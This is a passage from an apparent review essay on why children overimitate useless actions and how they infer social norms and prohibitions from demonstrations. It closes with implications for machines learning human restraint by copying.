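1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × e^(−β(n − 2)))

A small *p* keeps the list short, and a positive *β* favours long sequences. The values *p* = 0.1 and *β* = 1.4 best fitted children's behaviour.

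It helps to put the tapped box through this. "Tap, then open" has two actions, and the formula gives it a probability of 0.1. "Open" has one action and gets about 0.027. Three hypotheses fit a single demonstration in which the adult taps, opens the door and gets the sticker:

| Hypothesis | Weight beforehand | After the adult taps and opens | After the adult also opens without tapping |
|---|---|---|---|
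| Only "tap, then open" works | 0.1 × 0.973 = 0.097 | 78% | 0% |
| Only "open" works | 0.027 × 0.9 = 0.024 | 19% | 90% |
| Both work | 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.003 | 2% | 10% |

To act, the learner picks a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and then chooses at random among the sequences on its list. After one demonstration, she taps with a probability of 78% plus half of 2%, which is about 80%. Once she has seen the door open without a tap, that falls to half of 10%, or 5%. So this learner has good reasons to copy the useless step heavily at first, and she almost stops after a single counterexample.

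To test the model, Buchsbaum and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy that played music. In the first experiment the adult said that she did not know how it worked and tried out five sequences of three actions, each of them twice. A researcher secretly triggered the music by remote control, which let the team decide what the evidence pointed to. For some children the music followed one particular sequence of three. For others it followed several sequences that began differently but shared the same last two actions. For a third group it always played, so the final action alone could have been enough. A second experiment repeated the shared-ending evidence exactly, except that the adult now said that she knew the toy and would show the child how it worked. There were 27 children in each group, and the researchers counted only each child's first attempt:

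| What the child saw | Whole sequence of three | Last two actions only | Last action only | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence worked | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared ending, adult who did not know the toy | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Every sequence worked | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Shared ending, adult who was teaching | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children in the second row produced a pair of actions that they had never seen anyone perform on its own. No child did this when the same evidence came from a teacher. To account for the difference, the model adds a term for how the adult chooses her actions. An adult who does not know the toy might do anything, so her choices carry no extra information. A helpful teacher picks demonstrations that will lead the child to the right answer, so she would have no reason to keep showing three actions if two were enough.

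The model's figures correlated with the children's at 0.93 in the first experiment and 0.99 in the second, where Buchsbaum and colleagues kept the same values of *p* and *β*. That is impressive, although there were few proportions to match. Nearly half of the children with the teacher did something other than copy a working sequence. The results are also harder to apply to the tapped box than they seem, because nothing about squeezing or rolling a musical ball is *visibly* useless, so copying the whole sequence falls outside the strict definition of overimitation. The experiment shows that children weigh evidence and take teaching into account when they are unsure how something works, but not that they are unsure about a stick tapping a clear box.

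Buchsbaum and colleagues raise another possibility, which they did not test. A child who keeps seeing an action with no physical purpose may conclude that its purpose is social. Children could then learn norms, such as manners and rituals, through causal reasoning.

Whiten and colleagues describe a less demanding strategy, "copy-all, refine later". The learner copies everything now, because most of what adults do is useful, and drops the useless parts with experience. She does not need to believe that any particular step works, and she treats each one as provisional from the start. This fits the finding that by a second session children copy fewer of the useless actions but keep copying the useful ones.

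### Belonging

In *The Social Side of Imitation*, Over and Carpenter start from people's dependence on their groups and try to explain why the same child copies everything on one occasion and selectively on another. In their account, when a child mainly wants to learn how to get a result and trusts her own judgement, she copies only what is useful. When she wants to be like the adult, or feels pressure to conform, she copies everything, because copying is a way of telling the adult "I am like you".

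If they are right, who demonstrates should matter a great deal, and much of the evidence reviewed in *The social function of imitation in development* (Over, 2020) suggests that it does. German infants of 14 months copied the actions of someone who spoke German more than those of someone who spoke Russian. Australian infants of 18 months copied a warm, friendly adult's specific actions more than a cold one's, but 24-month-olds copied them whether the adult was warm or cold. Two-year-olds also copied an adult more closely over a live video link, where she could respond to them, than from a recording.

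These experiments cannot show whether a child copies because she likes the adult or because she wants the adult to like her. In 2009 Over and Carpenter kept the adult the same and changed the child's state of mind. Five-year-olds watched a video in which a group of shapes excluded another shape, or a similar video without the exclusion. Those who saw the exclusion then copied more of the adult's actions, and a later team found the same in American children aged three to six. This fits the idea that a child who feels at risk of rejection copies to be accepted. Over advises some caution, because exclusion also changes many other kinds of behaviour.

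An audience also affects whether children copy. In a 2011 experiment, four-year-olds went along with a majority's wrong answer in about 40% of trials when they answered in public, but almost never when they answered in private. This resembles the finding that children skip useless steps when the adult who demonstrated them leaves, although the experiment tested what children said, not whether they copied useless actions. Children can also copy to gain an advantage. Ten-year-olds imitated another child more if they knew they would soon have to persuade that child to eat unappealing cookies.

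People also copy when there is nobody to impress. Visitors at Edinburgh Zoo copied a stranger who had already walked away, and Whiten and colleagues doubt that social theories can readily explain this.

*The Perpetuation of Ritualistic Actions as Revealed by Young Children's Transmission of Normative Behavior* (Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins, 2014) reports an experiment with 42 four-year-olds in which the person who demonstrated the steps was not the person who would benefit from them. One adult put her favourite toy in a box and left. A second adult moved it to a different box and showed the child how to open that one, with a useless step such as tapping the lid three times with a stick. For some of the children, the second adult then left too. The first adult came back, could not find her toy, said she had never seen the new box and asked the child to get the toy for her. Children still performed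 the useless steps when they opened it.

A child who copied only to show her teacher that she had learned the lesson should have skipped the useless steps, because the teacher had gone and the person in the room knew nothing about them. In a second experiment, children did skip these steps, but only when the actions served a clear practical goal for an adult who had not seen them before. Nielsen and colleagues compare the steps to ritual, something people do because "this is how it is done here". On that reading, children may still be copying to belong, but to a group rather than to one adult.

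It is also unclear how early the motive appears. A 2025 study of 73 toddlers found no sign that they copied useless actions to affiliate at about 18 months, the age at which the Australian infants had favoured the friendly adult. The two results need not conflict, because the Australian team measured how closely infants copied an action's style, not whether they added a useless action. But a motive that is hard to detect at 18 months is unlikely to be the origin of overimitation, even if it affects how much children copy later.

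### Rules

Wanting to be like someone gives a child no reason to mind what other people do. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain that a child who sees the useless step as a norm will assume that everyone ought to perform it, including people who never saw the demonstration. Kenward reported in 2012 that children criticise someone else for skipping a useless step. Keupp and colleagues designed an experiment, published in 2013, to find out when children do this and whether a causal error or a wish to belong could explain it.

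They tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds on three games, each with a main apparatus and a separate part that was not connected to it. In one game, the adult turned a clock hand on the separate box, which did nothing, and then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. For half of the children, she emphasized the method. She first showed them that the bell could ring, then said that she would show them something else, "now I'm going to dax", and performed both steps. For the others, she emphasized the goal. She said only that she was going to ring the bells, and then performed the same two steps.

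The child then had a turn while the adult turned away and pretended to write. Next, a puppet played the game twice, once turning the clock hand and once skipping that step, and the bell rang both times. After each turn, the adult asked the child whether the puppet had done it correctly. Then the child had another turn.

Every child copied the useless step in at least one game on their first turn, and all but one did so on their second, after watching the puppet succeed without it. The rate of copying fell between the turns but remained high. A learner who copied only because she thought the clock hand rang the bell would have stopped, like the Bayesian learner whose tapping drops from 80% to 5%. The children also copied even though the clock hand was on a separate object, an arrangement that had ended copying on the Igloo. The results may differ because Lyons and colleagues had just rewarded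 the children in their study for spotting pointless actions in a training session, while nobody had told the children with the clock hand to be efficient.

Children protested in 29% of the trials in which the puppet left the step out, and about half of them protested at least once. They hardly ever protested when it included the step. Most of the protests (84%) used the language of rules, along the lines of "No, you must do it like this". Children who had learned to "dax" protested more than children who had learned to ring the bells, even when Keupp and colleagues counted only protests made after the bell had rung. By then, a child who believed only that the step helped ring the bell would have had nothing to object to.

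The five-year-olds' answers to the adult's question showed a similar pattern. They called the puppet's shortcut wrong and its full version right more often than they would have by guessing, whichever introduction they had heard, and did so more often after "daxing". The three-year-olds did no better than chance and mostly said that everything was correct. Since some of them had protested, the question may have been too hard for them.

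Keupp and colleagues consider how defenders of the other explanations could revise them. Defenders of causal error could say that children attribute some hidden, almost magical effect to the clock hand, but there is no independent evidence that they do. Defenders of belonging could add that children think everyone else should want to be like the adult too. That would explain the protests, but it doesn't follow from wanting to belong.

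Some features of the experiment may have inflated the protests. In a warm-up, the puppet made deliberate mistakes, such as trying to fit a puzzle piece into the wrong slot, and the researchers encouraged children to step in. Asking after every turn whether the puppet had played correctly also suggests that there is a correct way to play. Neither feature explains why the word "daxing" made a difference, but that difference was modest. How the adult introduced the game accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how much children protested, after accounting for age. About half of the children watched the puppet break the supposed rule several times and never clearly objected.

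The most important result for the argument about constraints is that the two introductions produced different amounts of protest but no detectable difference in copying. A researcher who had recorded only what the children did with the clock hand would have concluded that the introduction made no difference. So a high rate of copying is not evidence that children think the step is binding, even when they have seen that it is useless.

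### More than one reason at once

Few psychologists now think one explanation covers every case. Keupp and colleagues allow that a child may overimitate because of a mistaken causal belief on one occasion and a perceived rule on another. Over and Carpenter think a child learning norms wants both to learn something and to fit in, and learns how "we" ought to behave. Marsh and colleagues think this view explains a lot, but point out that it does not yet specify which cues lead a child to adopt one goal or another.

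An adult's choice of words may be one cue to copy. Clay, Over and Tennie, in *What drives young children to over-imitate?*, told 167 children aged four to six about an imaginary place called Blicketland. Some heard that people there "make the things work differently", some that people there "have ways to do things", and some that they talk with their hands and bodies. An adult then made two odd gestures at a box, such as sawing across the lid with the edge of her hand and presenting her elbow to it, and a second adult opened it. Older children were more likely to copy after hearing about ways to do things, and younger children were more likely to copy after hearing that things worked differently. A sentence or two of introduction is a slim basis for a conclusion, but the result agrees with the judgements of the puppet. Children's reasons for copying seem to shift between four and six, from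 how objects work towards how people do things.

Hanna Schleihauf and Stefanie Hoehl combine the explanations differently in their dual-process account. Faced with something new, a child copies quickly and by default, without weighing reasons. Once she knows another way, she can deliberate, and her feelings about the demonstrator begin to affect whether she copies. The account would explain why the preference for kind demonstrators appeared so late in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*.

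A two-process account would also explain some of the disagreement between laboratories. Experiments that show children a single method mostly measure what they do by default, so copying looks automatic and unaffected by who is demonstrating, whereas experiments that show two methods measure what children choose. But such an account can explain almost any result afterwards unless researchers state in advance what makes a child switch from one process to the other.

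### Which of these would make a copied step binding

The second step of the argument is that children treat the copied means as binding. How strongly their copying supports this depends heavily on why they copy.

If children copy out of causal error, they follow the unnecessary step only because they think it helps. A cook who believes that searing meat seals in the juices will sear it every time until she learns that it doesn't. She looks like someone following a strict rule, but she is pursuing her goal as efficiently as she knows how. The same goes for the Bayesian learner, even though it has made no mistake. Limits of this kind disappear as the learner gets better at understanding how things work, whereas one would want a constraint to remain.

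Copying in order to belong is more durable than copying from causal error, because the child already knows the step is useless. But it depends on someone whose opinion matters to her, and sometimes on whether that person is watching. She can drop the step when the adult leaves the room, or pick up a different habit from a friendlier adult. She also has no reason to insist that anyone else do it.

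Only a child who takes the step to be a rule will keep doing it after seeing that it is useless and also expect other people to do it. Some children do this by the age of five, and more readily if an adult presents the activity as having its own name and method. Even then, the rule may bind only people taking part in that activity. Turning the clock hand is part of daxing, but someone who just wants to hear the bell and has never agreed to dax may break no rule by lifting the barriers. Games and recipes have rules of this sort, which stop applying when someone does something else. A side constraint has to apply to anyone who wants the bell to ring, whatever they call the activity. The five-year-olds partly treated the step as a side constraint, since they tended to call the shortcut wrong even when the adult had talked only about ringing the bells. Keupp and colleagues suspect that these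 children were too quick to see a norm where there was none.

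## How one demonstrated action becomes a rule for everyone

The children who told a puppet off for leaving out a useless step had a hint, because the adult had presented the steps as a game with its own name. It is unclear how much they needed it. To go from watching one person do something to correcting another for doing it differently, a child has to see the action as deliberate, see it as the way the thing is done, assume that this applies to other people too, and then speak up. Michael Tomasello, Hannes Rakoczy, Marco Schmidt and others at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig have removed hints from the demonstration to see when children stop treating the action as a rule.

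Their experiments mostly follow one pattern. In a warm-up, a hand puppet called Max makes obvious mistakes, such as trying to push a ball through a hole with his nose when there is a hammer, so that the child knows it is fine to step in. An adult then does something odd with some objects while Max is away or asleep, and the child has a turn. Max comes back and uses the objects differently, and the researchers record whether the child protests.

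### On purpose or by accident

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, gave children the fewest cues that an action was a rule. They ran two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. In the first, a woman rummaged in her bag, said "Hmm", took out an object and a tool such as a hooked branch, and laughed at them. She then did something with no obvious purpose, like pulling the object towards her with the hook. For a third of the children, she first made eye contact and said "Look!" For another third, she was a stranger working at the next table who never looked at the child. The last third saw the stranger make the same movement by accident ("Oops!"). Max then moved the object in a different way, for instance by standing the branch on top of it and pulling.

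A child might still have thought the woman carried these things around because they had a purpose. So in the second experiment, an adult found junk on the child's chair, including a damaged snail shell and a crumpled piece of paper, and threw it into a trash bag. The objects later came out of that bag.

Each group had 16 children with four turns each, so the published averages translate into the number of turns, out of about 64, on which a child protested:

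| What the child saw | Objects from the woman's own bag | Junk from the trash bag |
|---|---|---|
| She showed the child the action | 25 | 15 |
| A stranger did it on purpose | 18 | 13 |
| A stranger did it by accident | 6 | 3 |

The accidents are the important comparison because those children saw the same movement and result, after the same warm-up and with the same puppet. If children protested because they liked the first movement better, or because they had got into the habit of correcting Max, they should have protested just as much after an accident. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds tend to treat a deliberate but arbitrary act as binding on anyone, even when nothing else suggests a rule. They call this "promiscuous normativity" and point out that the children are making the leap from "is" to "ought" that David Hume said was unjustified.

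The effect is weaker than its name suggests. After watching a stranger play with junk on purpose, children protested Max's version on only about one turn in five. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some were too shy to object, and note that protest is about as rare in some studies where the adult says outright that there is a right way. Their statistical test also compared the accident group with the other two groups combined. In the second experiment, the evidence for the most surprising claim, that children infer a rule from a stranger who isn't showing them anything, is 13 protests against 3. Protest was also defined broadly. It included saying "Push it with this one!", showing Max the first method or telling the adult that Max was doing it differently, as well as saying "You should not do it this way!"

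The children may also have copied the deliberate act more often than the accidental one on their own turn. If so, some may have objected only because Max was not doing what they had just done. The 2016 analysis does not address this possibility, but an earlier experiment did.

### The way it is done

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, showed 64 three-year-olds the same action but varied how the man performing it behaved. For half of the children, he took the objects out of his own box as if he knew them well and raised a finger at each step. For the other half, he came across an unfamiliar box, said "Huh, what's that?" and shrugged as he went through the same steps. With some children in each half, he used their names and made eye contact. With the others, he sat at a separate table and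 ignored them. He never named the game or used words such as "should".

Children protested on about 62% of turns if he had seemed to know what he was doing, and on about 28% if he had seemed to be making it up. Whether he addressed the child made no difference. When he seemed to know the objects, 15 of the 16 children he spoke to protested at least once, as did 14 of the 16 he ignored.

This was awkward for the theory of natural pedagogy, in which the psychologists Csibra and Gergely proposed that eye contact and being called by name prompt a child to treat what follows as general knowledge. If so, the children he spoke to should have protested more. Teaching may still matter in subtler ways. According to the title of a later paper (Butler et al., 2015), children use teaching cues to adjust the strength of the rules they infer.

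Children also copied the confident man more, exactly reproducing his action on 2.56 turns out of four, against 1.75 for the man who was making it up. So Schmidt and colleagues compared only turns on which the child had copied fully. Children still protested more after the confident demonstration (70% of such turns on average, against 42%). The same was true when they had copied only part of the action. A child's own copying therefore does not explain all of her protest. But protest does seem to depend on copying, since children protested only once on the 20 turns when they had not copied at all. Some of those children were probably not interested, though it would be odd in any case for a child to insist on a method she had not used herself.

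The children could have taken the man's confidence to mean that this was his personal habit, or that it was what everybody does with these objects. Schmidt and colleagues lean towards the second reading but say that their experiment does not settle it. The difference matters for the argument about constraints because nobody is obliged to share a stranger's habits.

### Binding on whoever joins in

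A child could also make a rule too broad. For example, moving a bishop sideways is a mistake in chess but fine when tidying up. *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), which introduced the Max method, tested whether children understand this difference.

An adult and a three-year-old first played with building blocks in the ordinary way. Then the adult taught the child a game called daxing, in which one block, half red and half blue, served as a die. A player could put a block through a hole in a wall only when the blue side came up. After a while, Max arrived and started building with the blocks. In half of the tasks he had announced that he was going to dax as well, and in the other half that he was not going to dax and would rather build.

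The 24 children protested much more when Max had said he would dax, although he did the same thing with the blocks either way. They held him to the rules of daxing because he had said he was joining in, not because they objected to building, which they had just been doing themselves. In a simpler version of the game, 24 two-year-olds showed the same pattern, but they told Max what to do without saying that it "does not go like this".

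In another experiment in the same paper, the adult demonstrated two ways of getting a block into a gutter. For some three-year-olds, she called one way daxing and treated the other as a mistake. For the rest, she presented both as equally good. Max then used that other way. Children who had seen it treated as a mistake often corrected him, and the rest rarely did. Both groups had seen the method before, so its novelty cannot explain the difference.

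Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call this an agent-neutral grasp of norms, meaning that the rule applies to whoever takes part, not just to the child or the person who taught her. "Everyone" is a slight exaggeration, however, because Butler et al. cite work in which children enforced norms differently depending on the type of norm and who had broken it.

The children in the 2008 study learned a named game, daxing, from a teacher, so their behaviour is little evidence of what children infer from watching. The children in the 2011 and 2016 studies did infer a rule from watching, but nobody tested how widely they thought it applied. Max never told them that he was doing something else. We therefore don't know whether children think a rule inferred from a single act stops applying when someone says they are doing something else, as the rules of daxing do.

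In *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, the philosopher Ingar Brinck (2014) doubts that games are the right place to study how children learn social norms. Brinck argues that the rules in these studies are constitutive, meaning that they define the activity, so there is no daxing without the rule about the blue side. Social norms, such as waiting for your turn to speak, regulate things that people would do anyway. On Brinck's account, young children in natural play do not treat norms as fixed obligations, and develop a practical sense of them by taking part and negotiating. If this is right, a child who corrects Max might be telling him that he has got the game wrong, much as she would correct him for calling a cow a horse. Side constraints apply outside any game, so they belong with the social norms.

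### Obligation or surprise

An onlooker gains nothing by correcting a stranger, so *The emergence of human prosociality* treats such corrections as a sign that the onlooker cares about the norm itself. For example, Max's way of moving a snail shell did the child no harm.

But a simpler explanation is that the child expected to see the same action again and objected on seeing a different one. The controls rule out a crude version of this, in which children object to whatever they have not seen before, but they do not rule out that children are good at predicting people. An action by someone who clearly knows the objects is a much better guide to what the next person will do with a branch than an accident or an action made up on the spot. The daxing result can also be read this way, since a puppet who says that he is going to dax and then builds a tower has done something unexpected. A child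 who was only predicting would have stronger expectations in exactly the conditions where the real children protested more.

To tell whether children protest because an action breaks a rule or only because it surprises them, an experimenter would need an action that is as unexpected as a violation but clearly allowed. If children protested at the violation but only stared at the allowed action, surprise alone would not explain the protest.

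Some evidence from other kinds of experiment suggests that children feel obliged to follow norms. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, invited 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. Each child chose the items she preferred, then heard an adult or another child recommend different ones, either as the norm or as a personal preference. Children gave up their own choice more often for the norm. Prediction has little to do with this, because there was nobody whose behaviour could surprise the child. Deference to adults does not explain it either, because the effect held when another child stated the norm. But the experiment stated the norms in words, so it shows that normative language influences children of this age, not that they infer a norm from a stranger's silent action. By the age of five, according to *The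 social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, children protest against violations in a competitive game even when the violation would benefit them.

Surprise and obligation may also be more closely related than they seem. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen when something surprises them. The infants showed surprise when a group excluded an individual who had behaved like everyone else, and when it welcomed one who had behaved differently. They expected people to act alike and to approve of others who did. This goes beyond noticing a departure, but it is still a prediction about how people react, and a child could make it accurately without feeling that anyone ought to conform.

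Taken together, the protests of three-year-olds seem to me compatible with either reading, and the evidence for obligation gets better towards five.

 

### Whether children need a special faculty for norms

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes develops a version of the simpler explanation into a general theory. She argues against the view that humans evolved a mental faculty specifically for norms. In Sripada and Stich's (2006) classic version of that view, one innate mechanism detects behaviour that suggests a norm and infers the rule. A second mechanism stores the rules and motivates people to follow them and to punish anyone who doesn't. Defenders of this view point out that norms exist in every society and matter a great deal, that children learn them early, and that people follow them for their own sake.

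Heyes replies that none of this requires an inborn faculty. Societies that face similar problems may arrive at similar solutions. Reading and writing are also important, but they are too recent for evolution to have produced a faculty for them. Early development would be good evidence of an inborn faculty only if children had no chance to learn about norms first. They have plenty, because adults "leak" their attitudes in emotional reactions and casual remarks even when they are not trying to teach.

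She also cites findings that are hard to reconcile with a faculty specialised for rules. Children and adults confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 learned that a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. They then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, giving explanations such as "that's not allowed". Children also disapprove of animals that behave unusually for their species, which is odd if the faculty evolved to detect social rules. When adults learn that other people share their opinion of a face or a piece of music, the same reward system in the brain is activated as by food or money.

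Heyes's alternative has two layers. The first is a set of general processes, such as habit and learning from reward, that people share with many other animals. People tend to like the familiar and dislike the unexpected, so they are friendlier to someone who behaves in the usual way. A child who scowls at unusual behaviour is in effect punishing it, whether or not she has a rule in mind. The second layer is the ability to think and talk about what is allowed or required. Heyes calls it a "cognitive gadget", a skill that children build up from conversation and other contact with people, much as they learn to read.

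Enforcement seems to start before children can talk about rules, as the theory would suggest. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, taught infants a simple game-like action and found that they corrected people who did it differently. The three-year-olds in the 2008 study are harder to explain, because in Heyes's model young children do not yet talk about norms, but these children were already telling Max that "it does not go like this". A defender could answer that they were repeating a phrase adults use when they correct people. Familiarity alone also cannot explain why children protested more after a deliberate act than after an accident that looked the same, so the first layer would have to include some sensitivity to other people's intentions.

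Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy made a similar point in a published commentary, that many of the studies with children control for how regular and familiar the actions are. Heyes replies in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022) that researchers rarely design these controls to test one theory against another. Instead, she argues, they derive a prediction from their own theory, that children have an inborn human capacity to share goals and attitudes with others, and count the theory as confirmed when the prediction comes true. Her complaint is reasonable for the accident condition, which rules out a mere preference for familiar actions. Nobody worked out in advance what children would do in that condition if they were predicting people's behavior from their intentions.

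Two other commentators, Birch and Theriault, thought that Heyes had said too little about the feeling of being obliged. She agrees, but doubts that the feeling is specific to norms. When she imagines a case of obligation, she feels something more like the general discomfort of being unable to decide whether to switch queues in a supermarket. Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023), in *Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity's Genes*, point to the hierarchies that social groups quickly form. Heyes takes from them the advice to check whether laboratory results hold outside simple, stable groups, such as a child, an adult and a puppet at a table. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* instead proposes that researchers stop looking for one mechanism behind everything that people call normative.

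If norms depend on a dedicated inborn faculty, a program that only copies behaviour lacks the means to turn the actions it copies into rules. If Heyes is right, a general learner could acquire norms, but largely through other people's reactions and explanations, which recordings of what people did only partly capture.

### What the process lets through

Children are selective about which actions they turn into rules. They discount accidents, give more weight to adults who seem to know what they are doing, and consider how conventionally a person behaves. Oláh and Király (2019), in *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, showed 45 three-year-olds videos of two people, one who used tools in the normal way and one who did not. The children were more willing to copy the conventional tool user's way of building a tower.

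Children prefer to copy people who act deliberately, confidently and in the usual local manner. None of these preferences depends on whether the action does any good, so a harmful action can satisfy all of them. In the dual-process experiments, for example, children at first copied antisocial models as readily as prosocial ones.

Confusing what is common with what is right has the same effect. Heyes cites a survey of adults in 30 European countries, who tended to rate questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable the more common they thought it was. On its own, this could mean that people who approve of something assume that others do it too. The music experiment is better evidence about which belief causes the other, because the children started with only information about what was common.

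What people do can also outweigh what they say about it. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* separates descriptive norms, which are what most people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which are what they think one should do. It reports that the group's actions had the stronger influence on young children. On that evidence, a child whose elders preach honesty but cheat at cards would be more likely to pick up the cheating. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, cite experiments in which adults in new surroundings quickly picked up both antisocial and prosocial norms and changed their behaviour to match. Their own study found that children also adjust to local prosocial norms.

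There is some counterevidence, since children copied a useless step less when it destroyed something the experimenter valued. The actions Max got wrong were all harmless, so the experiments with him cannot show whether a three-year-old would insist on a cruel one. But the children who spared the experimenter's property were probably drawing on something they already believed about harm. The inference from "she did it on purpose" to "this is how it is done" would not have stopped them from copying the destructive step. It applies equally to good and bad actions, so any protection against bad models has to come from elsewhere.

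## Learning what not to do from demonstrations

The rules children inferred in these experiments were mostly prescriptions, since they came from things an adult visibly did, such as tapping a lid or turning a clock hand. When someone follows a prohibition, such as not reading other people's private messages, an observer sees only that the person didn't do something, and there are many things people don't do even though no rule forbids them.

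*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) notes that a prohibition can be restated as an obligation, and vice versa, by negating the effect it concerns. But a demonstration can give a learner much more evidence of an obligation than of a prohibition. Suppose that an adult with no rule to follow would tap the sticker box before opening it one time in a hundred. A learner who starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that tapping is required should raise this to 50% after one demonstration and 99% after two, because tapping would be very unlikely without the rule. The adult also didn't shake the box, but that would be unsurprising even without a rule, so it is hardly any evidence that shaking is prohibited.

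### When a gap is evidence

A gap is evidence if the learner had good reason to expect something there. Suppose that four routes lead to work, all equally good, and that drivers with no rule to follow pick one at random each time. Over *n* trips, nobody takes the fourth route. Without a rule, the chance of this is (3/4)^n. With a rule that everyone keeps, it is certain. If the learner starts with a 1% probability that a rule forbids the fourth route, Bayes' rule gives

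P(forbidden | n trips) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (3/4)^n)

After 10 trips, the gap had only a 5.6% chance of arising without a rule, but the probability of a rule is still about 15% because the learner initially thought such a rule unlikely. The probability passes 50% at 16 trips and reaches about 76% at 20. Each trip multiplies the odds by 4/3, whereas each tap on the box multiplied them by 100.

These figures depend on drivers being free to take the fourth route and as likely to want it as any other. Here is what 20 trips would show if that were not so:

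| What drivers would do without a rule | Chance of the gap without a rule | Probability of a rule after 20 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Take the fourth route as often as the others | 0.3% | 76% |
| Take it on one trip in 100, because it is slower | 82% | 1.2% |
| Never take it, because the road is closed | 100% | 1% |
| Pick one route at random and stick to it (the same driver makes all 20 trips) | 75% | 1.3% |

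With the slower route, the learner would need about 570 trips to become as confident as she was after 20 trips with equally good routes, and with the closed road, no number of trips would help.

This is a serious problem for the hope that machines will learn human restraint by copying. The absence of an action is evidence of a rule against it only if demonstrators were often tempted to do it, and few people are ever tempted to do the worst things. A shop assistant who never steals is good evidence of a rule if he is alone with the cash every night, but not if he never goes near the till. A machine may also have options that no demonstrator had, such as sending a million messages in a minute, and their absence from the demonstrations is not evidence of a rule against them.

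The calculation also assumes that nobody ever breaks the rule, so a single trip on the fourth route would show that there is no rule. A learner might instead assume that people who have the rule still take the fourth route on 2% of trips. One breach in 20 trips would then leave the probability of a rule at about 12%, and 20 trips without a breach would give 68% instead of 76%.

Finally, every driver may dislike the fourth route, perhaps because it runs past a sewage works. Drivers would then avoid it just as they would if a rule forbade it, so the learner couldn't tell a shared dislike from a rule by watching ordinary trips, however many it saw. It would need to see what drivers do when the fourth route is by far the fastest, or how they react to someone who takes it.

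### How people work out what a rule forbids

Young children can learn from what someone passes over. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) describes a 2010 experiment in which someone picked blue flowers out of a box of mostly red circles. Three- and four-year-olds inferred that the person preferred blue flowers. This is much like the route example, except that the children inferred one person's preference rather than a rule for everyone.

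Research on how people learn prohibitions has mostly used examples of violations. A participant sees or reads about someone doing something forbidden, learns that it is against the rules, and has to work out how far the rule extends. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed that people do this with the "size principle", which researchers had already used to explain how children learn words. If several rules fit the examples, the learner favours the narrowest, and does so more strongly with each further example. If a broader rule were the correct one, some of the examples would be expected to fall outside the narrowest rule.

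The philosopher Shaun Nichols uses learners' inferences from missing examples to explain why people distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. In the experiments described in *Learning social rules* (2016), a post on the blog Judgment Misguided, participants learned a rule from examples in which someone did something that caused an outcome. They extended the rule to other actions that caused similar outcomes, but not to someone who merely failed to prevent one. They had seen no examples of failing to prevent an outcome, and they took this to mean that the rule didn't cover it. In *Rational rules*, a book-length version of the theory, Nichols tries to show that general-purpose statistical learning can produce many features of moral rules.

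Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that a single violation in which someone caused the outcome on purpose was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule, meaning one that forbids producing the outcome but not allowing it. They suggest that people are not born with a bias toward such rules but learn it as an "overhypothesis", a general expectation about what rules are like, because most of the rules they meet are act-based. In one study, participants first learned either three act-based rules or three rules that also forbade allowing an outcome. The second group was more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing the outcome too. In another study, learning three rules of the second kind had more effect than learning one. In a third, people who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered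 accidents.

So how a learner interprets a gap depends on the rules she already knows. This could help a machine that had learned many human rules before encountering a new one. But in all of these studies, participants learned that somebody had broken a rule. They already knew a prohibition existed and used the gap only to infer its limits.

Partington and colleagues tested whether people use such gaps as the size principle predicts. They invented an island with about a hundred inhabitants from two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers from one group and labelled each as breaking a rule. The question was whether the rule also applied to ribbon-wearers in the other group.

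If the rule covers everyone and each violator is an independent pick, the chance that all four come from a group that makes up 20% of the island is about 1 in 600. For a group that makes up 80%, it is 41%. The 480 adults responded to this difference, extending the rule to the other group 28% of the time when the violators came from the small group and 48% when they came from the large one. A simple Bayesian model with no prior leaning either way would have responded more strongly and limited the rule to the violators' group more often.

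Among 120 children aged five to eight, the seven- and eight-year-olds also considered the sizes of the groups. The five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the evidence. Five-year-olds already tell puppets off for skipping a useless step, so children seem to enforce rules before they can use this kind of gap to work out whom a rule covers.

### Treating everything unmentioned as forbidden

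Learners can also make a default assumption about actions they have not seen or heard about. Nichols and Gaus, in *Unspoken Rules*, call such assumptions closure principles. A learner might assume that an action is permitted unless someone has forbidden it, or that it is forbidden unless someone has permitted it.

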